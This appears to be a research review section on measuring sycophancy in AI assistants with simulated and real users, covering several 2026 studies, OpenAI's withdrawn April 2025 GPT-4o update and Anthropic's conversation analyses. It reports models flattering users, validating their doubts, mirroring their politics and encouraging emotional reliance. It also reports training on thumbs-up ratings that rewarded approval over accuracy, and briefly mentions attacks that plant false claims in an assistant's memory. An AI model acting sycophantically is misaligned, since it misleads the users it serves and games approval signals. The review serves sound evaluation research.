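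Most of the simulators were easier to serve than people. They gave complete information early, while people often left things out. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also complained less when things went wrong. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made one simulator less like people overall.

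Simulated users also rated the assistant too favorably. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like than people did, and reported being more willing to use it again. This matters for experiments like those of Williams and colleagues, in which simulated users supply the ratings. If simulated users reward friendly but unhelpful replies more than people would, a model trained on their ratings may learn a fault that real users would have discouraged.

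Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A test that relies on simulators may therefore be least informative about some of the users an assistant serves worst.

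Neither study measured sycophancy or memory, so their results can't be used to correct the figures earlier in this section. Those figures could be too low or too high. A polite simulator that gives up easily may never press a model hard enough to make it abandon a correct answer, and an invented history may state the user's beliefs more clearly and forcefully than a real one. Wang and colleagues' profiles always had all ten attributes filled in, whereas a real assistant might know two or three and be wrong about one.

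A system trained on generated users may also simply learn the habits of the generator. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) warn of this risk in *CAPTURE*, which presents a memory system built to distinguish a user's genuine change of mind from a false claim planted in a document. They therefore tested the system on another group's benchmark and on the histories of 40 real people, collected over two to three weeks, as well as on their own generated users. The results also depended on whether the attacker could adapt. On the generated users, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time, while an attacker that could study the system and adapt succeeded 24.7% of the time.

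As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard cases. If the assistants rank differently with people, the simulated ranking depended partly on the simulator.

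## Studies of AI assistants with real users

Researchers have less control over real users than over invented ones. They cannot reverse a person's beliefs and rerun the conversation, and they must not let anyone come to serious harm. But they can use real conversations and measure whether an assistant changed how people felt or behaved.

### Two weeks of students' conversations

Jain and colleagues combined real conversation histories with controlled questions. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged about 34,000 tokens.

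The researchers then gave these histories to five models, along with ten requests for advice. They adapted the requests from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases forum users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster was at all at fault. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

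The table shows how often each model gave a sycophantic reply without any history, and how many percentage points each kind of history added.

| Model | No history | Added by the student's conversations | Added by a profile drawn from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | No significant change |
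| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

When given a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore found no fault with the user in about 75% of its replies. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Giving the models the instruction with a blank profile would have separated the two effects.

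Unrelated, computer-generated conversations of similar length also added 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The figures for Llama are the least reliable, because the researchers had to leave out the gibberish it produced with 38% of the real histories and 55% of the computer-generated ones.

### Why mirroring depended on knowing the user

Jain and colleagues measured separately whether models slanted political explanations towards a student's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each described possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. On average, the history made no significant difference to the ratings.

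The models also guessed each student's politics, and the students rated the guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with 0.20 points more mirroring for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

A model can tell any user that they did nothing wrong, but it needs information about a user's politics to slant an explanation towards their views. A history full of questions about statistics software provides little of that information, and a wrong guess could move the explanation away from the student's views. The average over all students hides this dependence on accurate guesses, because Claude guessed accurately for only 45% of them and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%.

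This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control which students were easy to read. Those students may have talked about politics more, or held views that fit a familiar pattern.

### How this compares with invented histories

In Wang and colleagues' tests with invented users, a profile also did more harm than past conversations.

The studies had different results on whether the content of a history matters. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, nearly all the replies changed sides. But in Jain and colleagues' advice test, a model's understanding of the student's personality had no significant effect on how often it agreed. This is probably because Wang and colleagues' profiles contained an opinion on the question they asked, while the students' histories rarely related to the conflict in the Reddit post. Content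 also mattered in the political test, where the history could bear on the answer.

PersistBench's median failure rate for sycophancy was also higher than any model's rate here, which is expected because it selected for cases that models fail.

A test that uses real histories can still be unrealistic in other ways. Jain and colleagues reached the models through the developers' programming interface, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large differences between chatbots' behaviour through that interface and in the ordinary chat product. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026), ChatGPT's memory now combines information from past chats and updates it over time, so a profile made with a simple prompt in 2025 is only a rough substitute for it.

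### Five days of relationship advice

Jain and colleagues measured what models wrote, whereas Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied how chatbots affected users. In this Google DeepMind study, they randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots, and 992 people completed the study. One chatbot had no information about the user, one received summaries of the user's earlier sessions, and one received a description of the user based on a long questionnaire. Each participant discussed a set topic about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

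The table compares the two personalised chatbots with the one that had no information about its users. The figures are effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Memory of earlier sessions | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the chatbot knew them and personalised its replies | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Felt close to the chatbot | 0.03 | 0.08 |
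| Accepted impossible suggestions from the chatbot | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Regretted what they had shared or decided | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Were willing to follow its advice, first day | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Thought it acceptable to ask chatbots for advice, after the study | −0.23 | −0.16 |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel significantly closer to the chatbot or accept more bad suggestions. Closeness grew by 0.19 standard deviations a session across all three groups. Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 0.15 and of its usefulness by 0.12. For these daily measures, Akbulut and colleagues excluded lasting differences between people from the standard deviation, which makes the effects look larger than ordinary effect sizes. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the changing topics or the routine of daily surveys could explain part of the growth.

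The drop in willingness to follow advice on the first day is odd because the memory group's chatbot had no memories yet. It differed from the plain chatbot only in its instructions, which told it how to personalise. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the drop. The first day therefore happened to test the instructions without any memories, which Jain and colleagues' study did not do. A developer who compares an assistant with and without memory could easily mistake an effect of the instructions for an effect of the memory.

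People's behaviour also differed from their own reports. Participants in all groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but the logs contained an average of 3.34 personal disclosures a session with memory and 3.04 without, and the number grew faster with memory. The difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, a questionnaire alone would not detect it.

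Only one of the personalisation effects that the researchers had planned to test remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Participants whose chatbot used the questionnaire were more comfortable asking human experts for advice afterwards (0.29). The differences in willingness to follow advice, in disclosures and in what people thought acceptable came from exploratory tests without that correction, so some may be due to chance.

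### What five days can reveal

A five-day study can show people's first reactions and whether they start to fade. The questionnaire group began 0.39 points less willing to follow advice than the plain group, but the gap shrank by about 0.05 points a session. At that rate, about half the gap remained on the fifth day, and the rest would have closed around the ninth. A one-day study would have found only that personalisation made people less willing to follow advice. Five days is too short to tell whether the trend would have levelled off or continued until people trusted the personalised chatbot more than the plain one.

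The findings of no difference are also uncertain. Average closeness was about 4.2, and the memory and plain groups differed by 0.025 points, with a margin of error of about 0.25 points either way. Personalisation may therefore have had a modest effect on closeness that the study was too small to detect.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a longer study in which 1,364 people either talked to a chatbot every other day for three weeks or went without one. The chatbots had no memory of earlier sessions, and they either agreed with the user, stayed neutral or challenged the user's views. People with the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, an effect of 0.20), but they did not spend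 measurably less time with others.

Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, they also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, relative to friends and family. This shift appeared early and lasted all three weeks. A five-day study might have detected it, but could not have shown that it would last.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within four days. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

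Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, and the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. This test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

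None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The update also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test partly measured the same kind of approval that the model had been trained on. OpenAI believes that these ratings and other changes together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was generally true.

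A version can win such a comparison and still bother many people. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people talked to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6% of them, who tended to say that it understood them best, while the other 45.4% preferred to continue with one of the alternatives. Flattery may also please people at first and annoy them later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time.

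Users noticed the problem quickly, and Fortune (2025) reported that they posted many examples on social media. But this fault was obvious and affected ordinary conversations, unlike one that makes an assistant flatter only a few users who welcome it.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, sycophantic replies later fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in targeted tests. In early measurements of live use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. The agreement between the two kinds of measurement is reassuring, though OpenAI made both.

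### Release tests built from real conversations

Companies now use real conversations to look for faults such as sycophancy before a release. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports an automated analysis of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model judged 9% of the conversations sycophantic. The rate was higher for conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). It was also higher when users pushed back against Claude's answer (18%) than when they did not (9%).

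Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To test the new models, it took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be its own. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

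Testing a new model on conversations in which older models failed can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each give a sycophantic reply in 10% of conversations, at random. In the conversations where the old model failed, the new one will fail only 10% of the time, although it is no better. Having both models write fresh replies removes this effect. But the test still focuses on the older models' weaknesses, and a new model may have different ones. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training examples.

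OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with a similar bias, since they were built from difficult real conversations that earlier models had not handled well. One test measures whether the model encourages emotional reliance in users under 18, and Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the scores do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

### Realism, control and rare harm

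The last column of the table shows how many people each study would be expected to include from a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users.

| Study | Realism | Control | Duration | Expected from a 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Real histories, set questions | Same question with and without history | Two weeks | 1 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Live conversations on set topics | Random assignment | Five days | 20 |
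| Ibrahim and colleagues, main study | Live conversations on listed topics | Random assignment, including a group without AI | Three weeks | 27 |
| Anthropic's conversations | Ordinary use | None | Single conversations | About 750 |
| GPT-4o update | Ordinary use | Small A/B test before release | A few days | Up to 10 million |

The last figure is 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

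Averages can still hide such a group. Suppose a memory feature harms 2% of users by one standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average then changes by only 0.02 standard deviations, and a randomised study would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. Akbulut and colleagues had about 330 people in each group and designed their study to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations.

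Anthropic's conversation records include enough people to study a small group separately, but they don't show what happened after the conversations. The company says it cannot tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Only a company that runs an assistant can easily combine such records with a randomized experiment, by finding a group at risk in the records and then giving a safeguard to a random selection of its members.

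### What testers may not do to people

The researchers who beat KataGo let their attacking programs play as many games as they needed, because losing does a program no harm. Using the same method on people would mean trying many ways of treating them, then keeping and refining the most harmful ones. People would already have been harmed by the time the most harmful treatment was found.

Researchers avoid the situations in which harm is most likely. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) confined its sycophantic chatbots to harmless topics and blocked all others. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions for every group before the main study. That was the right decision, but it means their results describe a chatbot without one of its known faults.

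In studies with people, researchers deliberately keep the attack weak. Even if such a study finds little harm, an assistant may do much more harm to someone who asks it about suicide or debt.

Researchers can do the dangerous part of the search on simulated users, then test a mild version with people. Dezfouli and colleagues did something similar with their programs for steering people's choices. But a simulation can miss what makes real people vulnerable. Researchers can also study harm that is already happening by randomly giving some users a safeguard and ending the trial early if it clearly helps, though they can test safeguards only against harms that someone has already noticed.

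Participants also need a way to withdraw. Jain and colleagues let students delete any exchange they did not want in the study, and six students deleted 14 exchanges in total. Akbulut and colleagues explained the study's purpose to everyone afterwards, including people who had dropped out, and offered to delete their data. In its account of its A/B test, OpenAI mentions neither consent nor a later explanation. Withdrawal would be harder in a study that used people's own ChatGPT accounts, because Tech Times reports that deleting a chat does not delete the memories ChatGPT has derived from it.
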